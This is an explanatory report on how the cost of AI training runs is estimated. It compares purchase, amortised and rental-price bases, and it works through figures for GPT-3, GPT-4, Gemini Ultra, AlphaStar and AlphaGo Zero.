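# The largest AI training runs and the rise in spending per run since AlphaStar

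## What does the price of a training run include?

A training run is one continuous computation that sets the internal numbers, or parameters, of an AI model. The parameters start out more or less random, and the run adjusts them a little at a time until the model does its task well. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token) in a text. The training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. A game-playing system can learn by playing against copies of itself instead. Both methods are expensive because they repeat simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. By September 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.

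The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. For most language models a short rule comes close to the true total: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. The six has a simple origin, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out. Passing one token through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and then only the active part counts.)

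Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything about it. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and its first training stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The rule gives about 10^24 FLOP, which is modest by the standards of the largest developers. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models of that size.

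Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use accelerators, chips that do huge amounts of such arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, launched at $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. At peak speed an H100 does just under 10^15 FLOP a second, but real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for typical large runs. The first stage of Olmo 3's training achieved about 30%, including time lost to crashes and restarts. It used 512 H100s for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for another 35, or roughly 977,000 chip-hours.

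### Where the run sits in a model's development

Before the final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, test which ideas work and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) defines the final training run as all the computation that went into training the released model itself, including the later stages. The price of a training run therefore excludes the earlier work. It also excludes inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, although inference costs money for as long as people use the model.

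Even the final training run has several stages. Olmo 3 was first pretrained on a broad mass of text, then trained more briefly on a richer mix of mathematics, code and question-answering, and then trained to handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days, and post-training took only about nine more. In post-training, the model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers (reinforcement learning). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A price that covers only pretraining therefore risks missing much of what makes a current model good.

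Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole 56 days cost $2.75 million, based on 1,024 chips running around the clock at $2 per chip per hour. This counts all 1,024 chips throughout, though for 9.5 days pretraining used only half of them. The figure includes some experimentation, because the post-training team ran each stage several times to find the best settings, but it excludes the research that produced the recipe. The Olmo team is wary of single dollar figures, such as the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for its V3 model, and prefers to report elapsed time.

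### Three prices for the same run

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, expects them to last four years, and uses all of them for a single run of 90 days. The company is invented but its numbers are ordinary enough. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what academic researchers can afford to train, priced an H100 at $30,000. Four years is close to the working life of a leading chip at the top end of AI: Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. (A frontier model is one among those with the most training compute at the time of its release.)

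The hardware purchase cost of the run is the full price of the machines, which is $300 million for 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. Someone has to provide this money before the run can begin, so it is the right figure for judging who can afford to compete. It overstates the price of the run itself, because the developer still owns the chips after the 90 days and can train something else on them.

The amortised cost of a run includes only the share of the machines' life that the run uses up, plus energy. The simplest method, straight-line depreciation, spreads the purchase price evenly over that life. A 90-day run uses 6.2% of a four-year life, or about $18 million of the purchase price. At 1,000 watts a chip, the cluster uses 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average industrial price that Epoch AI uses in a model of data-centre costs, the energy costs $1.8 million,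 which brings the total to about $20 million.

Rental-price cost is what it would cost to rent the same chips from a cloud provider, regardless of who owns the machines. The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 2,160 hours), which would cost about $43 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rent already covers electricity, networking, the building and the provider's profit.

| Basis | The invented run | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
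|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase cost | $300 million | The machines, for their whole life | Energy, buildings, staff, data |
| Amortised cost | About $18 million, or $20 million with energy | 90 days' share of the machines, plus electricity | Buildings, staff, data, failed runs, experiments |
| Rental-price cost | About $43 million | Machines, electricity, building, provider's profit | Staff, data, failed runs, experiments |

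The cost of the same run can be given as $18 million, $43 million or $300 million, depending on the basis used, so a dollar figure means very little unless its basis is stated. The gap is just as wide for real models. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the run, including energy, was $40 million. Across the models they studied, rental prices gave figures about twice as high as amortisation did. They expect the rental method to overestimate costs for the largest developers, which mostly own their chips or have private deals for them.

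Each basis also has its own weaknesses. Purchase cost depends on what counts as hardware, since a chip needs a server around it and a network between the servers. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a single GPU by about 1.64 to include its share of a server, and by a further 1.23 to include the network. If the invented developer's $30,000 bought only the chip, the full purchase cost would be about $600 million, and the amortised cost would also double, to nearly the rental price.

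Amortised cost depends on the assumed lifetime of the hardware. At the start of 2022 Amazon lengthened the period over which it writes off its servers from four years to five, according to a company filing quoted by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, and the period has grown since. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports six-year schedules at all three big cloud companies, including Amazon, but argues that five years would suit AI chips better. The invented run would cost $12 million before energy if the chips were written off over six years, and $25 million over three. Cottier and colleagues reduce a chip's value as better chips come out, by about 28% in the first year, instead of by the same amount each year. Under their formula, the invented run would cost about $24 million if the chips were new at the start and about $17 million if they were a year old. All of these estimates are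 of the same order of magnitude.

Rental prices change with the market and have recently risen. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, links the rise to soaring demand for Anthropic's models and for open models. The same 90 days on the same chips would have cost $37 million at the first price and $51 million at the second. The latest generation of chips rents for more, at a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, though each hour also buys more computation.

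The items in the table's last column are large. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff, with their shares in the company counted as pay, accounted for between 29 and 49% of the total. Development, including experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, used between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as the final training run alone, with a middle estimate of 2.2. At that middle estimate, the invented run's $20 million becomes about $45 million, and if staff made up 40% of the total, the model would cost about $75 million to develop. These figures exclude the purchase of training data and the data-centre building, which the study did not try to price.

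### Why forecasters watch the spending

More training compute has generally produced better models, so predicting AI progress requires estimating how much compute the next runs will use. The two main ways to get more compute are to buy cheaper computation and to spend more money. Most of the growth has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The computation that a dollar of chips buys has grown only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in computation per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the periods differ and the match is probably partly luck.

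Another Epoch AI analysis, of frontier models since 2018, breaks down the growth differently. The number of chips in a run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Using more chips or running them longer directly raises the cost. Faster chips also cost more, but their price has risen more slowly than their speed. The H100 cost six times as much at launch as Nvidia's 2016 flagship but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

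A forecast of compute depends heavily on a forecast of budgets. If spending per run stopped growing, better chips alone would double the compute of the largest runs about every 1.7 years, compared with every 5.2 months on the recent trend. Chips also improve fairly steadily over the long run, whereas budgets depend on what investors and boards will accept, which can change within a quarter.

AlphaStar, the system DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is a useful starting point because it was expensive for 2019 and DeepMind published enough about the hardware for outsiders to estimate its cost. It also came just before large language models became the largest training runs, with GPT-3 following in 2020. But starting from a game-playing system can distort the trend. Epoch AI left DeepMind's earlier Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its long-run trend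 in training compute because most of their compute went into simulating games, and because including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Similarly, the more unusual AlphaStar's cost was for 2019, the slower the later rise in spending will look when measured from it.

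## How is a run's cost estimated, and why do published figures differ?

AI developers rarely say what a run cost, so most dollar figures come from outsiders. They usually start from the amount of computation and get to a price in two steps:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the work one chip actually does in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the training compute by it gives the hours a single chip would need for the whole run. The total doesn't depend on how many chips share the work, because 1,000 chips for 100 hours and 100 chips for 1,000 hours both come to 100,000 chip-hours. When a developer publishes the number of chips and the length of the run, as the Olmo team did, the first step is unnecessary.

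Most of the disagreement comes in with the price, which can be a rental rate or an amortised one.

### GPT-3 as a worked example

The best-known early figure of this kind is $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Li calculated it in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Li used 3.14 × 10^23. Li based the calculation on Nvidia's V100 chip running at 28 trillion FLOP a second, or about 10^17 an hour. At that speed, the run needs about 3.1 million chip-hours, or 355 years on one chip. At Lambda's price at the time, $1.50 an hour, that costs a little over $4.6 million.

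Li calls the speed of 28 trillion FLOP a second theoretical. It is double the V100's rated 14 trillion, because the chip can work twice as fast with less precise numbers. Li left out the V100's tensor cores, special circuits that raise the peak to 112 trillion, because he did not expect them to deliver close to the full gain. The calculation makes no separate adjustment for utilisation, but 28 trillion is 25% of 112 trillion, and 25% is a believable utilisation for a large run, so the resulting estimate is reasonable.

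Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives $1.1 million for the same run on the same chips. Two inputs account for the fourfold difference from Lambda's estimate. Epoch AI assumed 35% utilisation, which reduces the chip-hours by a factor of 1.4, and a price of $0.52 per chip-hour, which is lower than Lambda's by a factor of 2.9. The $0.52 is the purchase price of a V100 spread over two years of constant use, and it excludes the rest of the server, networking, electricity and any profit margin. Epoch AI estimated that electricity would have added about $167,000.

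### How Cottier and colleagues charge hardware to a run

The most careful public cost model is the one from Cottier and colleagues, whose multipliers for servers and networking came up in the previous section. Their amortised cost has this form:

amortised hardware cost = value per chip at the start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term turns chip-hours into chip-years. The 0.32 is the rate at which a chip loses value, and it comes from the pace of hardware progress: the computation that a dollar of GPU buys has grown by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.38-fold. (Multiplying 0.14 by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 0.32, a shortcut that is close enough for runs of a few months.)

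GPT-3 can again serve as an example. A V100 sold for $11,458 in 2018, or about $23,800 with its share of a server and network. If the chip was a year and a half old when training began, that hardware was then worth about $14,700. A year's use costs 32% of that, roughly $4,700, or 54 cents an hour. Multiplied by Lambda's 3.1 million chip-hours, this gives $1.7 million before energy, compared with $4.6 million at Lambda's rental price. The result is consistent with the study's estimate of $4 million for the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development. Dividing that by the study's development multiplier of 2.2 gives $1.8 million for the training run.

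The depreciation rate has a modest effect on the estimated cost. When Cottier and colleagues varied it across its plausible range, from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, costs changed by between −15% and +10% on average. At a faster rate, the chip loses a larger share of its value during the run, but it is also worth less when the run starts.

Google's TPUs are harder to price, because Google rents some of them out but has never sold them. Cottier and colleagues made a low and a high estimate. For the low one, they started from an estimate that an Nvidia H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment cost $8,665 to make, then adjusted for the TPU's lower speed and earlier date. That gives about $2,200 for a TPU v4, the 2021 generation, excluding the cost of designing the chip. The high figure, about $12,100, is their estimate of what Nvidia would have charged for a GPU of the same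 performance. They used the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. Their estimates for the three earlier generations were also close to $5,000.

Energy costs are simpler to estimate. The cost model starts with the rated power of the chip and its share of the server, then multiplies by the fraction of that power the equipment draws in practice, 75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs. It adds 10% for cooling and power distribution in the largest companies' data centres, or 25% elsewhere, and prices the total at the average industrial electricity rate.

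Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for the four models whose full development they studied (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B) by counting named contributors. The GPT-3 paper lists 25, GPT-4's lists 284 and Gemini's lists 941. Outsiders can't know how much of each person's time went into the model, so for most contributors the study assumes between 5 and 80%, with a middle value of 20%. Median pay, including company stock, is $330,000 a year. For Gemini the assumptions vary by role, and the 428 people listed simply as contributors each count for about 1% of a full-time job. Staff still made up 49% of Gemini Ultra's estimated cost, a share Cottier and colleagues think may be too high.

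There is less evidence on experiments. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the computation of the main run, which is a minimum because it leaves out failures and tests. The developers of OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration, smaller models took about 63% of the computation. The multiplier of 2.2 is a reasonable middle value for these cases, but there are few of them, and none is a recent frontier model.

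The study has a separate set of cost shares for each of its two bases. For the final run alone, averaged over frontier models, accelerator chips make up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%. For the full development of the four models, hardware of all kinds makes up 47 to 64% and energy only 2 to 6%. Staff make up the remaining 29 to 49%, or 19 to 33% if company stock is left out.

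### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Published estimates differ most for two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The rental figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

| Basis | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million | $30 million |
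| Rental price, final run (Stanford HAI) | $78 million | $191 million |
| Amortised hardware, whole development (Cottier and colleagues) | $90 million | No separate dollar figure |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | "More than" $100 million | No figure |

The first two rows come from much the same research. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the cost work for Stanford HAI and then extended it in their own paper, so the gap between the rows comes mainly from the price per chip-hour. For the rental figures, they used the three-year commitment rate from old cloud price lists, which is well below the on-demand rate. They chose it because quotes from cloud providers were lower than the public list prices.

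For GPT-4, the rental figure is about twice the amortised one, which is the usual ratio. For Gemini Ultra, it is more than six times as high because Google used its own TPUs. The amortised figure is based on roughly what the chips cost Google to produce, while the rental figure is based on what an outside customer would pay Google. By the study's formula, a TPU v4 with its server and network costs about 38 cents an hour when new and 20 cents an hour two years later. A cloud price of $1.30 an hour would be more than six times the lower rate.

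This also changes which model was more expensive. GPT-4 has the higher amortised cost, but Gemini Ultra costs far more at rental prices. The amortised ranking depends on what Google paid for its TPUs, which nobody outside the company knows. If each had cost $12,100, like an equivalent GPU, instead of the assumed $5,200, Gemini Ultra's amortised cost would be closer to $70 million. A cost estimate should reflect Google's cheaper chips, but the uncertainty about their price makes it unclear whether GPT-4 cost more.

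Altman's figure has no stated basis. When asked at an MIT event whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The figure has still been widely repeated. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, cites it alongside Lambda's $4.6 million for GPT-3, which is an outsider's estimate of the rental cost of a single run rather than an executive's remark.

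The best guess is that Altman meant the cost of the model's whole development. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for this cost $90 million. If hardware was at most 64% of the total, the total was at least $140 million. Altman's remark would then be consistent with the $40 million estimate for the final run, though that estimate could also be too low.

Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range for amortised costs of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for runs on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for runs on TPUs. That range is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours and the unit price of the chips. They consider the chip-hours accurate to within a factor of three, and the price to within a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs.

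Both methods could be checked against known costs for only two models, neither of them a commercial flagship. Meta's log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, dividing the project's grant in proportion to energy use suggests that the main run cost $1.2 million, compared with $2 million by the rental method and $0.8 million by the amortised method. The amortised estimate was low both times, by a factor of nearly three for OPT-175B. Two cases are limited evidence, but they give some reason to suspect that published amortised figures are too low.

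### The $3 million record

Early estimates were even less reliable. In January 2023 Epoch AI listed Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics and science, as the most expensive system in its data, at $3.27 million. Minerva ran on TPUs, for which Epoch AI had no prices, so the estimate used the average trend in computation per dollar across 470 GPUs, including gaming cards. Several generations of data-centre GPUs gave about 2.5 times less computation per dollar than that trend, probably because Nvidia charges a large premium for them. The estimate also left out servers, networks and energy.

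Estimates for PaLM, the Google model on which Minerva builds, show how much the choice of price mattered. Epoch AI estimated its training cost at $3.2 million and listed three estimates by others, of $9.2 million, $17 million and $23.1 million, all based on cloud prices. The $17 million estimate is the reported chip time multiplied by Google's cloud price for TPUs. The $9.2 million estimate uses Lambda's price for an Nvidia A100 instead, and the $23.1 million estimate is based on training compute rather than chip time. Google was then offering 55% off for a three-year commitment, which alone would reduce $23.1 million to $10.4 million. Stanford HAI's later estimate, which uses three-year prices, is $12.4 million.

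Epoch AI said its cost estimates were probably too low. Where it could price the actual GPUs, costs were about twice what the trend suggested. Overall, it thought the true cost of a run was about twice its estimate, with a 90% range of 0.4 to 10 times the estimate. For Minerva, that gives a best guess of $13 million and a range from under $3 million to $65 million.

The larger problem was that a more expensive run had already finished. GPT-4 completed training in August 2022, five months before the study appeared, but OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023. Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the run cost about twelve times the Minerva figure. Epoch AI had limited its claim to publicly known systems, and the same limit applies to any list of record runs.

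### Which inputs are most uncertain now

Disagreements about GPT-3's cost were over hardware speed and price, since its training compute was nearly certain, but the compute used for the newest models is often a guess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Even for the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI could estimate costs for only 48 of the 138 qualifying large models.

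When developers publish nothing, Epoch AI estimates a run's compute from what is known about the chips and how long they ran, or from the model's design and training data. If neither is possible, it infers the compute from models with similar benchmark scores. This last method is a weak basis for a dollar figure, because a developer that trains more efficiently will get a high score for less money, and the estimate will be too high.

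Estimates also differ because they assume different utilisation and prices. In 2026, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of two Chinese companies' runs using essentially the same formula as Lambda's 2020 calculation, but with ranges instead of single numbers: 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Their utilisation range is below Epoch AI's usual figure because the runs used Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links to other chips. They also raised the peak speed by about half for a model whose developer reported using an 8-bit number format, since chips can calculate faster with less precise numbers.

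Reinforcement learning makes costs harder to estimate. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process many thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its own attempts, one token at a time. The chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory again for each new token, so they spend much of their time waiting. Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilisation, but they give two ranges for it: 5 to 20% in their main text, and 1 to 10% where they describe the simulation behind their results. The table applies both ranges to the same amount of computation, 10^24 FLOP on H800s. Each cost range runs from the highest utilisation at the lowest chip price to the lowest utilisation at the highest chip price.

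| Kind of training | Utilisation | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15–35% | $1.2 million to $5.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning, range in the main text | 5–20% | $2.1 million to $17 million |
| Reinforcement learning, range in the simulation | 1–10% | $4.2 million to $84 million |

Counting the FLOP is also harder. The rule of six covers only the learning, and generating each token the model writes takes another two FLOP per parameter. The developer pays for generating an attempt even if the training program discards it, so an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were.

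Utilisation during reinforcement learning had little effect on a run's cost while reinforcement learning was a small last step. Suppose it takes a fifth of a model's training compute, and pretraining takes the rest at 23% utilisation. If reinforcement learning runs at 10% utilisation, it accounts for 36% of the run's cost. If it runs at 3%, it accounts for nearly two-thirds, and the whole run costs about 1.8 times as much as it would at 10%, for the same number of FLOP.

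## What did AlphaStar and the other game-playing systems cost?

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players each build an economy and an army and try to destroy the other's buildings. Players act in real time and see only part of the map, and AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In 2019 DeepMind, a London AI company with the same parent as Google, entered it anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three of the game's races (the factions a player can choose). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, October 2019) ranked it above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Oriol Vinyals estimated that 50 to 100 players worldwide could still beat it, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence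 can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

### A league of twelve agents

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The expensive part was the reinforcement learning that followed, in which copies of the system played one another and training adjusted their parameters according to who won.

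An agent that only plays against itself tends to cycle through the same strategies. *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the October results, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, and no version is better than the last. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents at the same time. Three main agents, one for each race, trained against themselves and past players from the whole league. Three main exploiters played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

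The league also saved frozen copies of its agents as extra opponents, almost 900 by the end. These copies no longer learned, so they added much less to the cost than that many agents in training would have. The nine exploiters were a bigger expense, because each trained on as much hardware as one of the three main agents. Only the main agents played on Battle.net, so three-quarters of the computing went on training partners.

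### Pricing 405,504 TPU-hours

Each agent trained on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs for 44 days, which makes the total easy to work out:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

The run would have cost $3,244,032 at Google's public price of $8 an hour for a third-generation TPU. The Register published the same figure in *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019), within days of the paper, and assumed that DeepMind had paid far less.

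The calculation depends on whether "a TPU" means a single core, a chip with two cores, or the device that Google rents out. That device has four chips and eight cores, as TechTarget reported when Google opened its larger TPU clusters to customers in 2019. The $8 price was for a whole device.

| Meaning of "32 TPUs per agent" | Devices for all 12 agents | Cost at $8 per device-hour |
|---|---|---|
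| 32 cores | 48 | $0.41 million |
| 32 chips | 96 | $0.81 million |
| 32 four-chip devices | 384 | $3.24 million |

The last reading is correct. Vinyals and colleagues write that each agent used 16 eight-core devices to choose moves and another 128 cores, or 16 more devices, to update the parameters, for a total of 32 devices.

Eight dollars was also the highest price on Google's list. Customers who let Google interrupt their work at any time paid $2.40, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU*, and those who committed to three years got a 55% discount. AlphaStar would have cost $0.97 million at the interruptible rate and $1.46 million at the three-year rate. The three-year figure is the right one to compare with Stanford HAI's $78 million for GPT-4, which also uses three-year prices.

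All of these figures leave out the ordinary processors that ran StarCraft itself. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once, on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. Across the league, that is 50,400 cores, or 53 million core-hours over 44 days. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* includes a worked example in which a small virtual machine with roughly one physical core costs 9.5 cents an hour. At that price, the processors would have cost $5.1 million, more than the TPUs. But DeepMind used interruptible machines, and if the discount was 70%, as it was for TPUs, the processors cost about $1.5 million. That would bring AlphaStar's list price to about $4.8 million.

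DeepMind tested AlphaStar partway through training, which shows what the later spending achieved. After 27 days, or $2.0 million of TPU time at $8 an hour, it was in the top 0.5% of players. The remaining 17 days cost another $1.25 million and took it to the top 0.15%. These figures cover only the league. The imitation stage and the paper's many smaller experiments, which tested one component at a time, would add to the total.

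Google's own cost was much lower. Cottier and colleagues put a third-generation TPU chip at about $5,300, or $10,600 with its share of the server and network. AlphaStar's 384 devices held 1,536 chips, so the hardware cost about $16 million to buy, excluding the ordinary processors. If the chips were a year old when training began, their formula gives a cost of about 28 cents per chip-hour. The run took 1.62 million chip-hours, so its amortised cost was about $460,000, or $500,000 with energy, which is about a seventh of the public on-demand price. Their error range for TPUs is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, so the cost could be anywhere from $100,000 to $2.5 million.

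### Conflicting FLOP counts

Informal estimates of AlphaStar's training compute differ by a factor of 40, from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the disagreement comes from misreading the hardware.

The highest estimate is for an earlier version, which beat two professional players 5–0 in test matches. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post about those matches, gives 14 days of training and 16 TPUs per agent, and shows around 600 players in the league. Only a fraction of them can have been learning at any time, because new players joined throughout and older ones were frozen, but the estimate counts 16 TPUs for each of the 600 for the full 14 days. The lowest estimate uses the correct league size of 12 but treats each TPU as a single chip.

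With the hardware counted correctly, 405,504 device-hours at 420 trillion FLOP a second and 33% utilisation gives 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is the best-supported of the three estimates, though the 33% is an assumption and may be too high. AlphaStar has only 139 million parameters, and each agent's learner processed about 50,000 game steps a second, so the rule of six would give just 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the learning. That is certainly too low, because AlphaStar applies the same parameters repeatedly to the different units on the map, and the rule leaves out the computation for playing the games. Even so, the hundredfold gap is a reason not to rely on the higher figure. The dollar estimates are safer because they start from hours of hardware, which the paper gives.

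### AlphaGo Zero's $35 million

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned the board game Go from nothing but the rules. A figure of about $35 million for its training comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind had not said how many machines played the training games, so the post works the number out:

machines = games × moves per game × seconds per move ÷ seconds in the run

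A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days played 4.9 million games. At about 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, playing that many games in three days takes 1,595 machines. With four TPUs in each machine and a price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, the three days cost $3.0 million. The full-strength version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games with a network twice as deep. Assuming each move took twice as long, the same method gives about 5,700 TPUs and a cost of $35.4 million.

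This estimate is probably about four times too high. Google charged $6.50 an hour for a "Cloud TPU" with four chips, according to the launch announcement quoted by AI Impacts, but the post applies that price to each of the four TPUs in a machine. If DeepMind was counting single chips, a whole machine should cost $6.50 an hour, and the 40-day run comes to $8.8 million. The figure of four TPUs per machine is also uncertain. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes such a machine for AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs, and the post assumes that the training games used the same kind.

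Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tried to estimate what Google itself had paid. He guessed that cloud prices were about ten times Google's internal costs, which reduces the $35 million for the final run to roughly $3 million. He put the whole project, including earlier experiments, at $3–10 million. If the $35 million should have been $8.8 million, his method gives less than $1 million for the final run. The amortisation formula from Cottier and colleagues gives a similar figure of about $1.1 million for 5.4 million hours on two-year-old first-generation chips. Both results rely on the blog post's count of TPUs, so they aren't independent.

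Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has given hardware prices that provide a partial check on that count. Carey quotes a report in which Hassabis says the system trained on hardware that cost up to $35 million and was also used for other DeepMind projects. That is a purchase price, and it matches the $35 million rental estimate only by coincidence. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports that Hassabis gave a figure of $25 million, but for only four TPUs. That can't be right, since each chip would have cost over $6 million, and the figure makes much more sense as the price of the training cluster. Spread over 5,700 TPUs, $25–35 million is $4,400 to $6,200 each. Cottier and colleagues' low estimate for a first-generation chip with its share of a server is $4,300, so DeepMind's TPUs were most likely single chips, and $8.8 million is the better rental estimate.

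Only part of the hardware cost should be attributed to AlphaGo Zero. According to the American Go Association, Hassabis later said that DeepMind stopped the run before finding the system's limits because "we needed the computers for something else".

### Why self-play needs so much computation

A self-play system has to produce its own training data, as a language model does in reinforcement learning, and producing that data took almost all of AlphaGo Zero's computation.

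Before each move in a training game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, and each simulation normally required a pass through the neural network. Over 29 million games of about 211 moves, that comes to nearly 10 trillion passes. Silver and colleagues updated the network's parameters 3.1 million times, using 2,048 board positions each time, or about 6.3 billion positions in total. So the system made roughly 1,500 passes for each position it learned from. Learning from a position takes about as much computation as three passes, so playing took around 500 times as much computation as learning.

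AlphaStar doesn't search ahead like this, and its TPUs were split evenly between playing and learning. It was expensive because its agents needed to play an enormous number of games. An agent takes thousands of actions before it finds out whether it has won, and that single result is weak evidence of which actions were good. In the January version, each agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft. The October version used twice as many TPUs per agent for about three times as long, so if practice grew in proportion, each agent played for more than 1,000 years.

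A run on a large cluster can be cheap if it is short. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games and overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training, according to Verdict. At $6.50 an hour for every four chips, those four hours cost about $33,000. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero with 5,064 processors and 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute. Even at a third of their peak speed, 5,000 of Google's second-generation chips would do that much computation in under half an hour, so the FLOP figure probably leaves out self-play.

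### Was AlphaStar ever the costliest run?

AlphaStar probably never held the all-time record. The table compares it with AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. The dollar figures cover accelerators only, and the amortised ones exclude energy.

| Run | Rental price | Amortised cost | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | $8.8 million, or $35 million as first published | About $1.1 million | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
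| AlphaStar (2019) | $3.2 million | About $0.5 million | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | About $1.7 million | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP |

AlphaGo Zero cost more than AlphaStar on both price measures, and its hardware also cost more to buy, at $25–35 million against about $16 million. Including the processors that ran StarCraft raises AlphaStar's rental price to $4.8 million, still well below AlphaGo Zero's $8.8 million. The order would change if AlphaGo Zero used half as many chips as the blog post inferred, which is possible.

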